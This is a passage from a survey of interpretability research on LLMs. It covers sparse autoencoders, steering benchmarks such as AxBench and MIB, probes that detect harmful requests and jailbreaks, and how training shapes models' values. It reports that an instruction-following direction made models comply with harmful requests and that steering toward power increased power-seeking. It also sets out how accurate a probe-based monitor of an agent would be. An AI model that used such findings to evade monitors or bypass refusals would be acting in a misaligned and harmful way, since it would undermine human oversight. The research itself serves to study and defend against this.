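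*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for image models. It labels whether each concept is present and where, then trains extra units on whatever the named concepts don't explain. When only facial concepts were used, the reconstruction error was 1.40–1.47 times as large in the background as in the face. An earlier method, trained only on whether concepts were present, had ratios of about 1, so its facial concepts also carried information about the background. For models that generate images, *CASL* (2026) keeps an ordinary SAE and learns a linear map from its latents to named concepts.

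These methods make a concept easier to find and change, but they give up some of the independence of an ordinary SAE, which can learn a latent for greed without any labels. A latent trained on greed labels can be as entangled with other concepts as any other direction derived from labelled examples.

### Real conflicts and different questions

Many apparent disagreements disappear once the claims are specific. A probe can detect formality even when patching has no effect on warnings, because the probe tests what the activation contains and patching tests what this output depends on. The same difference can explain why the direction that works best as a probe may steer the model badly. TCAV and steering can also differ because TCAV measures sensitivity to a tiny change, while a large steering step may take the activation past a threshold in a later layer. An SAE without a formality latent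 doesn't contradict a successful probe, since SAEs can split or miss concepts.

Even two SAEs can have latents that match by one measure and differ by another. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares latents by their decoder directions, when they are active, and how removing them changes the output. It proves that latents' decoder directions and when they are active can vary independently, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. In the small network, the directions for caution and formality have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but only caution affects the output.

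Two results conflict only if they are incompatible answers to the same question. The sensitivities of −0.6 and 0 conflict if both are supposed to measure the effect of making a reply more formal while changing nothing else. Similarly, if an SAE's list of the latents in a steering direction is supposed to describe how the prompts differ, a listed latent that is almost never active on those prompts is a conflict. In such cases, researchers can change only the concept in the inputs and measure the result.

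Suppose greed appears to make the purchasing agent less likely to take a commission when measured by TCAV with a classifier, but more likely when measured by the difference in means. The researcher can write pairs of tasks in which the agent's instructions differ in greed but match in caution, honesty and length, then check whether the agent's choice changes. If it doesn't, both methods' directions probably contain something besides greed. If greedier instructions consistently make the agent more likely, or consistently less likely, to take the commission, the researcher knows which method got the sign right for those tasks.

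## How the methods compare on the same tests

If two methods give different results for greed, rewriting the agent's instructions can show which was right in that case, but not which method to use for the next concept. Benchmarks help with that choice by running many methods on the same models, examples and concepts. They cover three tasks: detecting a known concept in a text, steering a model towards it, and locating the part of the network that a computation uses. A method can be among the best at one task and the worst at another.

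### How AxBench works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE latents in two Gemma 2 models. Each concept comes with texts that contain it and texts that don't.

For detection, each method scores every new text. The benchmark reports the AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

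For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from its own run of the test. A model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The response got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A model steered towards China answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0.

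### Good detectors that steer badly

Stanford NLP's public leaderboard averages results over two layers in each of two models. In concept detection, the difference in means has an AUC of 0.942 and a linear probe has 0.940. An SAE latent has an AUC of only 0.695 when chosen by its existing label, but 0.917 when chosen using labelled examples. Many of the failures therefore came from relying on the existing label.

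A classifier that only counts words, without looking inside the model, scores 0.914 on concept detection. This may be the most revealing detection result, because most of the concepts can evidently be recognized from a text's vocabulary. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence that a method could detect greed in an agent that never mentions money.

The steering results look very different. Prompting the model to include the concept scores 0.894, the difference in means 0.239, an SAE latent 0.165 and the linear probe 0.098. The probe ranks second of the 12 methods in detection but last in steering, which fits the difference between directions that detect a concept and directions that encode it. Using labelled examples to pick the SAE latent helped so much in detection, but it doesn't help in steering, where the score is 0.157 with them and 0.165 without.

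Methods that train a direction specifically for steering do better. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, averages 0.543, and a later method, RePS, averages 0.720. The current leader is HyperSteer, which trains a second network to produce a steering direction from a description of the concept. Its average of 0.917 covers only two of the four settings. In those two it scores 0.742 and 1.091, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting, which is close to a tie on a scale that goes up to 2. (The leaderboard calls this measure a win rate, but a win rate could not exceed 1.)

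Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the papers use the same concepts. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 on the smaller Gemma model for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. No method on the leaderboard exceeds 0.756 for that model. But the paper's test used different instructions and replies of 64 tokens instead of 128, so the gap is weak evidence that LoRA works better.

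### Did AxBench use the wrong latents?

Jørgensen and Hansen thought AxBench had treated SAEs unfairly, because the labels came from language models' descriptions of the latents. They instead used topic tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their own posts on the Stack Exchange forums. For 11 forums, they measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag. They discarded tags with too few posts and latents with little sign of affecting the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They then steered the larger Gemma model with these latents, tuning the strength separately for each one.

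On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still scored worse than prompting, so the paper's subtitle, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", is true only of some baselines. Most of the gap to prompting disappeared on the rating for the concept alone, so the lower overall scores must come mainly from replies that are less fluent or follow the instruction less well.

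Two controls help explain the improvement. A hundred random latents with their original labels scored about as low as in AxBench, so the new set-up alone didn't raise scores. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better latents, not just from relabelling them.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides good independent evidence that labels are a problem. For 215 latents, the researchers could reliably describe both the texts that activate the latent and the words it promotes, but in 70.7% of cases the two descriptions did not express the same concept. One latent responds to the word "alone" and promotes words such as "horrible" and "cruel". Someone who used it to steer towards solitude would get a poor score, even though the latent has a clear effect.

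However, AxBench starts with a concept and tests a latent chosen to match it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen search all pairs of concepts and latents and keep the best matches. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an analyst interested in a given concept, such as greed, will find a latent that steers toward it. The tags may also be easier than the original concepts, since prompting did better on them too.

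Other ways of selecting latents have had mixed results. One filter keeps latents according to their measured effect on the output. On the leaderboard, it raises the SAE's score in the larger Gemma model from 0.191 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.140 to 0.470 at another. But when Liu and colleagues tried it on the smaller model, it did about 6% worse than no filter, averaged over different shares of latents kept. Their own selection method did 23.2% better than no filter, which scored only 0.140. SAELogits, which combines several latents, scores 0.351 at the later layer of the larger model, well below prompting at 1.072.

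I think poor selection and labelling explain much of the gap between SAEs and other ways of changing activations in the larger Gemma model, but much less of the gap between SAEs and prompting. The improvement may also depend on the model, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with SAEs.

Usha Bhalla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prompting in 2024, when they compared SAEs and probes with two "lenses", methods that translate activations into words from the model's vocabulary. The lenses were best at simple, concrete interventions, but changing activations often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better. Prompting is hard to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It is the right comparison for someone who wants to control a model, but it is less relevant to someone who wants to know what a direction represents,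 because a prompt can make an agent greedy without revealing anything about how the model represents greed.

### Detection with poor data

A probe needs labelled examples, which may be few, unbalanced, partly mislabelled or unlike the data the probe is later used on. SAEs could help because, if each latent matches a concept, a probe that uses only a few latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

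Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 datasets, mainly on the larger Gemma model. Their design imitates a researcher who tries five ordinary classifiers on validation data and uses the best one on the test data. They checked whether the test results improved when the researcher could also choose probes based on SAE latents. Choosing on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

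With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. With little data or unbalanced classes, adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance. With wrong labels or unfamiliar texts, validation data would be misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse in both conditions.

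Latents can generalise badly. For example, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. An analyst who had tested it only in English would have mistaken it for a latent about living rooms.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look good. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, but the ordinary probes were still limited to one token. When the ordinary probes could combine tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

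### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a practical safety problem, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, phrases meant to get around a model's refusals. Others contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as a count of the words in that request, so a probe could not do well just by detecting alarming words.

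The researchers trained their probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes, which can use the whole activation, were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes with at least five SAE latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected probes with access to only a few latents to generalise better than ordinary ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

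The SAEs also helped the researchers discover that harmful and harmless prompts in the original data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the main test, which probably helped the ordinary probes as well. The team still gave SAE research a lower priority because of this negative result and others from the same period.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs find the right concepts. He expects that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better, because a classifier that uses a few sensible concepts isn't guaranteed to be more robust than one that uses the whole activation. He would find the test fairer if people read the latents' labels and decided which latents the probe may use. I find this convincing as a defence of SAEs as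 descriptions of a model, but for detecting harmful requests the ordinary probe is still simpler and more accurate.

### Why an accurate probe can give mostly false alarms

Smith and colleagues see linear probes as a low-compute way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour. Whether this works depends on how rare the behaviour is, which AUC doesn't take into account.

Suppose a probe for greed monitors 100,000 purchasing decisions, and 1 in 1,000 is greedy. The probe detects 99% of greedy decisions and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others. It therefore flags 99 of the 100 greedy decisions and 999 of the 99,900 others. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are correct.

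This probe is far better than any on the AxBench leaderboard. If the scores of greedy and other decisions follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.9995, compared with AxBench's best average of 0.942. Under the same assumption, a probe with an AUC of 0.942 and the same false alarm rate would detect only about 46% of the greedy decisions, and about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

Reducing false alarms is more useful here than catching the few greedy decisions the probe still misses. If the rate of false alarms fell from 1% to 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be correct. If the probe were instead combined with a second check that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 91% of the decisions flagged by both would be greedy. But a second probe trained on the same examples would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so the second check should use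 a different method, such as having a person read the agent's messages.

### Locating what a computation uses

A probe may detect a variable that the model never uses. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses interventions to score how well methods locate circuits and variables. The benchmark covers name completion, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four open models.

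In the benchmark's part on circuits, each method ranks a network's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections, replaces the rest with their values from a different prompt, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. This share, called the circuit's faithfulness, is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with every connection replaced, and 1 if it matches the whole model. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One of their two scores is the average distance from 1, so the best score is 0.

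Patching each connection separately takes too long in larger models. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient, much as TCAV estimates the effect of a step along a CAV. The estimate from one gradient can be inaccurate because the later layers are not linear, so another version averages gradients at several points between the two prompts. On name completion in a small Qwen model, the average distance was 0.15 with one gradient, 0.02 with several and 0.72 for random circuits. In GPT-2 small, both versions scored 0.03.

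Surprisingly, patching every connection exactly scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in the Qwen model. This may be partly because the method is slow, so Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it. It also measures the effect of one connection at a time, which can poorly predict the effect of removing many together, for example when backup heads take over for a removed head.

In the part on variables, a method has to find where an activation stores a particular quantity, such as the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Suppose the correct answer is the first option in one question and the third in another, and the two questions label their options with different letters. If researchers copy only the position from the second question into the first, the model should give the letter of the first question's third option. If they copy the letter by mistake, it will give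 a letter from the second question. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

For this variable in Llama-3.1 8B, directions trained to make such swaps succeed scored 74% on grade-school science questions, averaged over layers, compared with 69% for individual neurons and 55% for SAE latents. The comparison between neurons and latents is fair in one important respect, because the researchers used training examples to learn which units to swap in both cases. The trained directions have an advantage because they were optimised for the same measure that the benchmark uses, though on different questions.

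The methods don't rank in the same order for every variable. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carried 1 in addition problems such as 17 + 25. In the smaller Gemma model, SAE latents reached 44% in their best layer and the trained directions 35%. None of these methods exceeded 65% in either model tested, so the models may not represent the carried 1 as a separate variable, or the methods may have missed it.

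The benchmark has since received new entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits. Methods that use non-linear maps substantially improved the scores for finding variables. Such maps can fit almost any algorithm, so the result for variables still needs a control on untrained networks.

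The table sets some of the results from all three tasks beside the baseline that matters most for each.

| Task and measure | Method | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on AxBench (AUC) | Difference in means | 0.942 | Word counts: 0.914 |
| Detection on AxBench (AUC) | SAE latent with original label | 0.695 | Word counts: 0.914 |
| Detection on 113 datasets (share won) | Probe on SAE latents | 2.2% | Ordinary classifiers: the rest |
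| Steering on AxBench (0 to 2) | Difference in means | 0.239 | Prompting: 0.894 |
| Steering on AxBench (0 to 2) | SAE latent with original label | 0.165 | Prompting: 0.894 |
| Steering on AxBench (0 to 2) | Linear probe | 0.098 | Prompting: 0.894 |
| Locating the answer's position, Llama (successful swaps) | Trained directions | 74% | Neurons: 69% |
| Locating the answer's position, Llama (successful swaps) | SAE latents | 55% | Neurons: 69% |
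| Locating a circuit, Qwen (0 is best) | Attribution patching, several gradients | 0.02 | Random circuit: 0.72 |

### What the benchmarks leave out

All these tests start with a concept or variable that someone has already named, so they don't test the main reason to use an SAE, which is to discover concepts no one has named. A test of discovery would need to hide an unexpected cause of a model's behaviour and see who finds it. It would also need strong baselines, since even a semantic search of the training data has done well in such an exercise.

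Marks points to another use of SAEs that these tests don't cover. If an SAE has a separate latent for a concept, it may be possible to remove that concept's influence even when nobody can collect examples that isolate it. He and his colleagues used latents this way to remove the influence of gender from a classifier of people's professions, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

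The concepts tested are also much simpler than values. Many are topics, and the variables in MIB are things like the position of an answer. The closest to a value is harmful intent, which is a property of the user's request rather than a priority of the model. No test here requires a method to recognise greed in an agent's choice when nobody mentions it, or to predict whether honesty will take priority over profit when the two conflict. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the rankings may not hold for current models.

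None of these tests includes TCAV. Linear probes are the closest substitute for a CAV, and their results are relevant to how well a CAV detects or steers, but they don't test the TCAV score. Attribution patching is closer to that score because it also uses gradients, and its results suggest that an estimate from a single gradient can be accurate in one model and much less accurate in another. Researchers could test TCAV directly on MIB by computing TCAV scores for variables such as the answer's position and checking whether the scores predict the effect of swapping those variables.

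## What has been found about human values inside language models

Benchmarks such as AxBench and MIB don't cover values, but several groups have looked for values inside language models. Most of them use a linear probe or a difference in means to find a direction for a value in the model's activations, then steer the model along it to see whether its output changes. Their results are good evidence that models represent values and that changing these representations changes what models write. There is much less evidence that the values guide a model's own choices, and very little about how the network computes those choices.

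### Values expressed with and without a prompt

A chat model may recommend caution because of its training or because of an instruction in the system prompt to value security. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared what happens inside the model in these two cases. They mainly studied chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and checked their conclusions on others with up to 32 billion.

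The researchers collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots, all relevant to Schwartz's ten values. The models answered these messages with an empty system prompt and again with one instructing them to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers took the average activation for answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. This gave an "intrinsic" vector and a "prompted" vector for every value.

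"Intrinsic" here means only that no system prompt mentioned the value. Almost any good answer to a question about protecting a house from burglars will express security, whatever the model's priorities. The method would also produce an intrinsic vector for power from a model that hardly ever favours power, as long as a few of its answers express it. The vector is therefore evidence that the model has a concept of the value. To show that the model holds the value, researchers would need to measure how often its answers favour that value when the question also allows answers that favour others.

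The two vectors for a value overlap but are not identical. Han and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, to find the direction in which the two are jointly strongest, which they call the shared axis. For example, if the intrinsic vector for security is (3, 1) and the prompted one is (3, −1), the shared axis is (1, 0). The two vectors differ along the perpendicular axis, and they call one end of it, (0, 1), intrinsic-unique and the other, (0, −1), prompted-unique. For steering, they removed the overlap differently, by subtracting from each vector the part that lies along the other. This turns the intrinsic vector in the example into (0.6, 1.8).

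The table gives the average effect of steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the ten values in five languages, using vectors taken from English text. The questionnaire is Schwartz's own.

| Vector added | Change in questionnaire score (6-point scale) | Change in free answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
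| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The questionnaire gains are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the layer using the same questionnaire. Both kinds of vector also made the model express the target value more in dilemmas that set two values against each other. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering towards benevolence reduced both. These results show that the representation can affect the output, but they don't show what the model would prioritise without steering.

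The prompted vectors also shared a component unrelated to any particular value. Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one gave similar vectors for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Han and colleagues suspected that this shared component represents following instructions. Adding it made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests and helped them follow some harmless instructions, such as using a particular grammatical gender in a translation.

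This may partly follow from how they built the vectors. Every answer in the prompted condition came with an instruction to prioritise the value, so expressing the value also meant following the instruction. A greed direction extracted by telling a model to be greedy is likely to include some obedience too.

### Why successful steering doesn't validate a direction's meaning

If a direction represents security, it should also relate sensibly to the directions for other values. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this with 20 values and seven steering methods. For each method, they subtracted the average of all 20 directions, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, and compared these similarities with those Schwartz's circle predicts. These are the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

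| Steering method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Difference in means (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Rotating the activation (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Following a learned path (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Optimised on preferences (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Optimised on answer probabilities (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Approximate training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | −0.06 |

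The last three methods look for whatever change makes the model prefer the desired answers. They steered about as well as the others but showed no significant correlation with the circle.

A direction that favours strong convictions of any kind would pass the steering test, because the other option in the test is a neutral answer. To detect this, Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19, correcting for some directions being strong in general and some values being easy to increase. The methods that recovered the circle tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposing ones, while the effects of the other methods barely followed the circle.

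A direction may be meaningful even if it matches the circle poorly, since the circle describes people and models may organise values differently. An optimised direction could also contain parts that don't affect behaviour but change its angle to other directions.

Even the best correlation, 0.51, is only moderate and leaves about three quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained. The reported probability that it arose by chance, less than 10⁻¹³, is also too low, because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent when they come from only 20 directions. Some examples had several value labels, which could make related values look more alike. When the researchers favoured examples with a single label, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two groups of methods remained.

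Han and colleagues found a similar arrangement in their shared axes, which clustered into Schwartz's four broad groups of values, but not in the axes that separate intrinsic from prompted vectors. This supports the view that the shared part carries most of a value's meaning. It also suggests that instruction-tuned models keep at least the coarse structure, though Abootorabi and colleagues found a weaker match after tuning with every method.

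### From descriptions of a value to decisions

A model could process definitions of equality correctly but fail to identify an unequal situation. To test this, *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the activations of six open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, as they processed abstract descriptions of ten values, including equality, curiosity, patriotism and rest. GPT-4o rated how strongly each word in a description related to the value, and the probes learned to predict these ratings.

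The probes also worked on descriptions of concrete events, such as children spending hours deciphering an old diary, which illustrates curiosity without naming it. In all six models, probes generally scored higher on texts about their own value than on texts about others, and this was also true of the reasoning behind decisions. The probes had therefore learned more than the value's name. But the reasoning was written to reflect a given value, so a high score means that the model recognised the value in an argument, not that the value had motivated it.

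Zhang and colleagues then steered the models with the probe directions. Steering toward a value made models more likely to judge an event relevant to it and to choose the matching action in a dilemma. It had no clear effect on whether the models judged an abstract description to be about the value. They suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors that steering can't move.

They also mention a simpler explanation, which seems more likely. The models were already almost certain about the abstract descriptions, whereas the researchers had removed the most clear-cut events and dilemmas from the other tests. Suppose steering adds 1 to the logit of "relevant". This raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.6%. The same steering can therefore appear to have a strong effect in one test and none in another. To learn whether abstract concepts are really harder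 to steer, researchers would need abstract descriptions that leave the model as unsure as the events and dilemmas do.

### Value neurons

In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for values in individual neurons. Their method, ValueLocate, selects neurons whose activations differ between opposite sides of a value. They used 640 descriptions of values and 15,000 questions about everyday scenarios, based on Schwartz's four broad groups of values. Changing the selected neurons shifted the values that four language models expressed more effectively than the baseline methods did.

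The evaluation covered only the values expressed, not fluency or reasoning, so the change may have damaged the text without this being detected. The value groups also overlap. As Su and colleagues point out, enjoying life counts towards both self-enhancement and openness to change, so a neuron that responds to it could seem relevant to either.

*Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) instead looks for neurons that are active for one value and not for others. It measures how often a neuron is active in texts about each of 12 values, converts these frequencies into shares p that add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

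entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₂ log p₁₂)

A neuron that is active only for security has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active for all 12 values has an entropy of log 12, or about 2.48. The method selects neurons with low entropy, which excludes general-purpose neurons but may also exclude a neuron that contributes to both security and conformity, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle.

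Han and colleagues define value neurons by what the neurons add to the residual stream. The method keeps neurons whose output has a strong component in the plane of the intrinsic and prompted vectors, then sorts them by their nearest axis. Amplifying neurons near the shared axis often increased value expression more than amplifying the others. Neurons on the intrinsic side seemed to respond to broad context, such as personal projects and overcoming setbacks for achievement, while those on the prompted side responded more to explicit keywords.

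The first two definitions are based on when a neuron is active and the third on its effect on later layers, so they may select different neurons. All three begin to locate the parts of a model involved in expressing a value, but they don't show how those parts detect a situation or turn it into a choice, so that computation remains largely unknown.

Xu and colleagues compared neuron-based steering with other steering methods on the same data. They wrote dilemmas about 12 Chinese social values, such as the rule of law and friendliness, and translated them to obtain 86,400 examples in six languages. Across four models, adding a difference-in-means vector raised agreement with the value-aligned action by an average of 5.87 points, compared with 3.50 for a method based on value-specific neurons. SAE steering, available for only two of the models, was stronger in some settings and harmful in others.

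In these dilemmas, however, the alternative usually puts personal or short-term gain first, so a direction that represents respectable behaviour in general could improve the scores for all 12 values. Testing each direction on the other 11 values, as Abootorabi and colleagues did with Schwartz's values, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory divides moral judgement into six foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained a linear probe for each foundation in small OLMo models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Each probe had to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones with a similar topic, length and structure. All six probes reached perfect accuracy in at least one layer, but the test sets were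 tiny because there were only 40 pairs of sentences per foundation.

The angles between the probes' directions are more informative. In OLMo-2 1B, the moral directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, that Reblitz-Richardson tested in the same way. The moral directions evidently have something in common, which could be morality or emotion, because moral sentences are also more emotional than neutral ones and the experiment did not control for emotion.

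The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, should form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold communities together, should form another. The probes' directions showed no sign of this grouping. The statistical test was very weak, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. The predicted grouping would therefore fit best by chance 1 time in 10. But in OLMo-2 1B it never ranked higher than fourth.

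Abootorabi and colleagues did find some separation between the two families of foundations in larger models. Using the difference in means, they found that the average cosine similarity was about 0.10 higher within families than between them. This doesn't directly conflict with Reblitz-Richardson's results, because Abootorabi and colleagues used a revised list of foundations and placed four of the six in the second family. The results also depend on whether the directions detect or encode a foundation. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, the average similarity was 0.22 with probes and 0.41 with the difference in means.

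Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as one where a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane formed by the directions for its two foundations, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs of foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that most of the rest represents the conflict itself. This conclusion is hard to establish with 16 training pairs per dilemma and 2,048 numbers per activation, because noise and differences in topic would also fall outside the plane.

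These moral directions formed early in training. Over the first 5,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B, their average similarity rose from 0.06 to 0.34 and the probes' accuracy rose from chance to 97%. A model that has learned only to predict text already has moral concepts, so finding them in a chat model is no evidence of what its later training taught it to prioritise.

### How later training changes values

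Post-training typically begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often follows. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (July 2026) followed the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through these stages.

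The test has 43,960 questions, each of which lets an answer favour one of two values from a list of 265. A language model grades how far the answer favours each value, and the researchers combine the grades into a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. This comes closer to measuring the values a model holds than a questionnaire does, because it uses ordinary requests and sets values against each other. But it uses only the tested model's answers, not its activations.

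Values changed most during instruction fine-tuning and DPO. Those related to safety, such as sensitivity to trauma, rose during fine-tuning and then fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning had little effect, possibly because its tasks had answers that a program could check.

Refusals complicate these results. A model can show respect for intellectual property by refusing to copy a book, so one that refuses often will seem to hold that value strongly. Across 12 leading models, many of the value rankings correlated strongly with how often a value calls for refusal, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. When the researchers rewrote the test to avoid refusals, the affected values still tended to rise and fall together, so refusal is only part of the explanation.

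Liu, Xu and colleagues (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, 2026) trained three base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. On the questions covered by training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data, so a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would typically favour the Democratic answer more than 70% of the time. Further fine-tuning on balanced data removed the preference, but DPO on balanced data left most of it. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly reports that DPO amplified values learned in fine-tuning, whereas PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that penalises changes from the starting model, largely preserved them.

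Models with similar final preferences differed in how stable those preferences were. Liu and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to push Llama models that leaned Republican. The push flipped 16% of answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage of training, but only 6% in those that had leaned Republican from the start. The second group may have leaned further, because any model that agreed with Democrats less than 40% of the time counted as leaning Republican. Still, the difference illustrates why a model's current answers aren't enough to show how stable its preferences are.

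### Predicting the changes from preference data

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tries to predict which values a dataset will teach, so that researchers could correct the dataset before training. It compares the activations for preferred and rejected answers. The average difference gives a direction for the whole dataset, and the dot product of this direction with each value's direction is used to predict which values will rise most. The predictions were generally better than chance. Activations worked best for DPO, while for fine-tuning, a separate model that represents the meaning of text did well without access to the trained model's internals.

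The researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive. In one case, the method wrongly predicted that training on a dataset meant to reduce harm would make Olmo safer. It compared only the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset, and the preferred ones were safer. But they were still less safe than what Olmo would have written anyway, and training on them made it less safe.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use SAE latents instead. They look for latents whose activity differs significantly between preferred and rejected answers, and treat each as a hypothesis about what the model will learn. They applied this to Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, and found that training on it made a model easier to jailbreak. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* reports that DPO on Dolci and on another dataset, Tulu 3, made models substantially more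 likely to answer harmful requests. This agrees with the fall in safety values during Olmo's DPO stage.

Latents also suggest how to correct the data or the reward. One option is to subtract a concept's score s, multiplied by a chosen strength λ, from the reward r:

r′ = r − λs

Suppose two answers have rewards of 5 and 4 and flattery scores of 2 and 0.5. With λ = 1, subtracting the flattery scores gives corrected rewards of 3 and 3.5, so training now favours the second answer. Another option is to ask for flattery in the prompt during training. Because the prompt already elicits flattery, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit.

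To test such corrections, Bhalla and colleagues added traits such as formality and overconfidence to 5% of the training prompts for a Llama model. All four of their methods reduced the traits, although deleting the relevant words worked less reliably for broad traits. Because the researchers knew which traits they had added, this part of their work tests whether a known trait can be removed, not whether latents would reveal an unexpected one.

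The most direct way to check which training data caused a behaviour is to change the data and retrain. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a harmful behaviour that arose on its own during the DPO stage of OLMo 2. The researchers rank the training examples by their estimated contribution to the behaviour, either remove the top 30,000 or swap their preferred and rejected answers, and repeat the training. If the ranking is right, the retrained model should show the behaviour less often than a model retrained on the original data.

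### Weaknesses the studies share

Most of these studies begin with a list of values made for people, but a model's answers may vary along other lines. In the Olmo study, the two largest differences between value directions seemed to separate safe from unsafe values and emotion from logic. Abootorabi and colleagues also describe work by Yipeng Kang and colleagues, who used SAEs and questionnaires to map which values influence which inside models, and found that the maps differed from those for people. A study that tests only Schwartz's ten values could miss a priority that isn't among them, such as avoiding controversy, which a chat model might well have.

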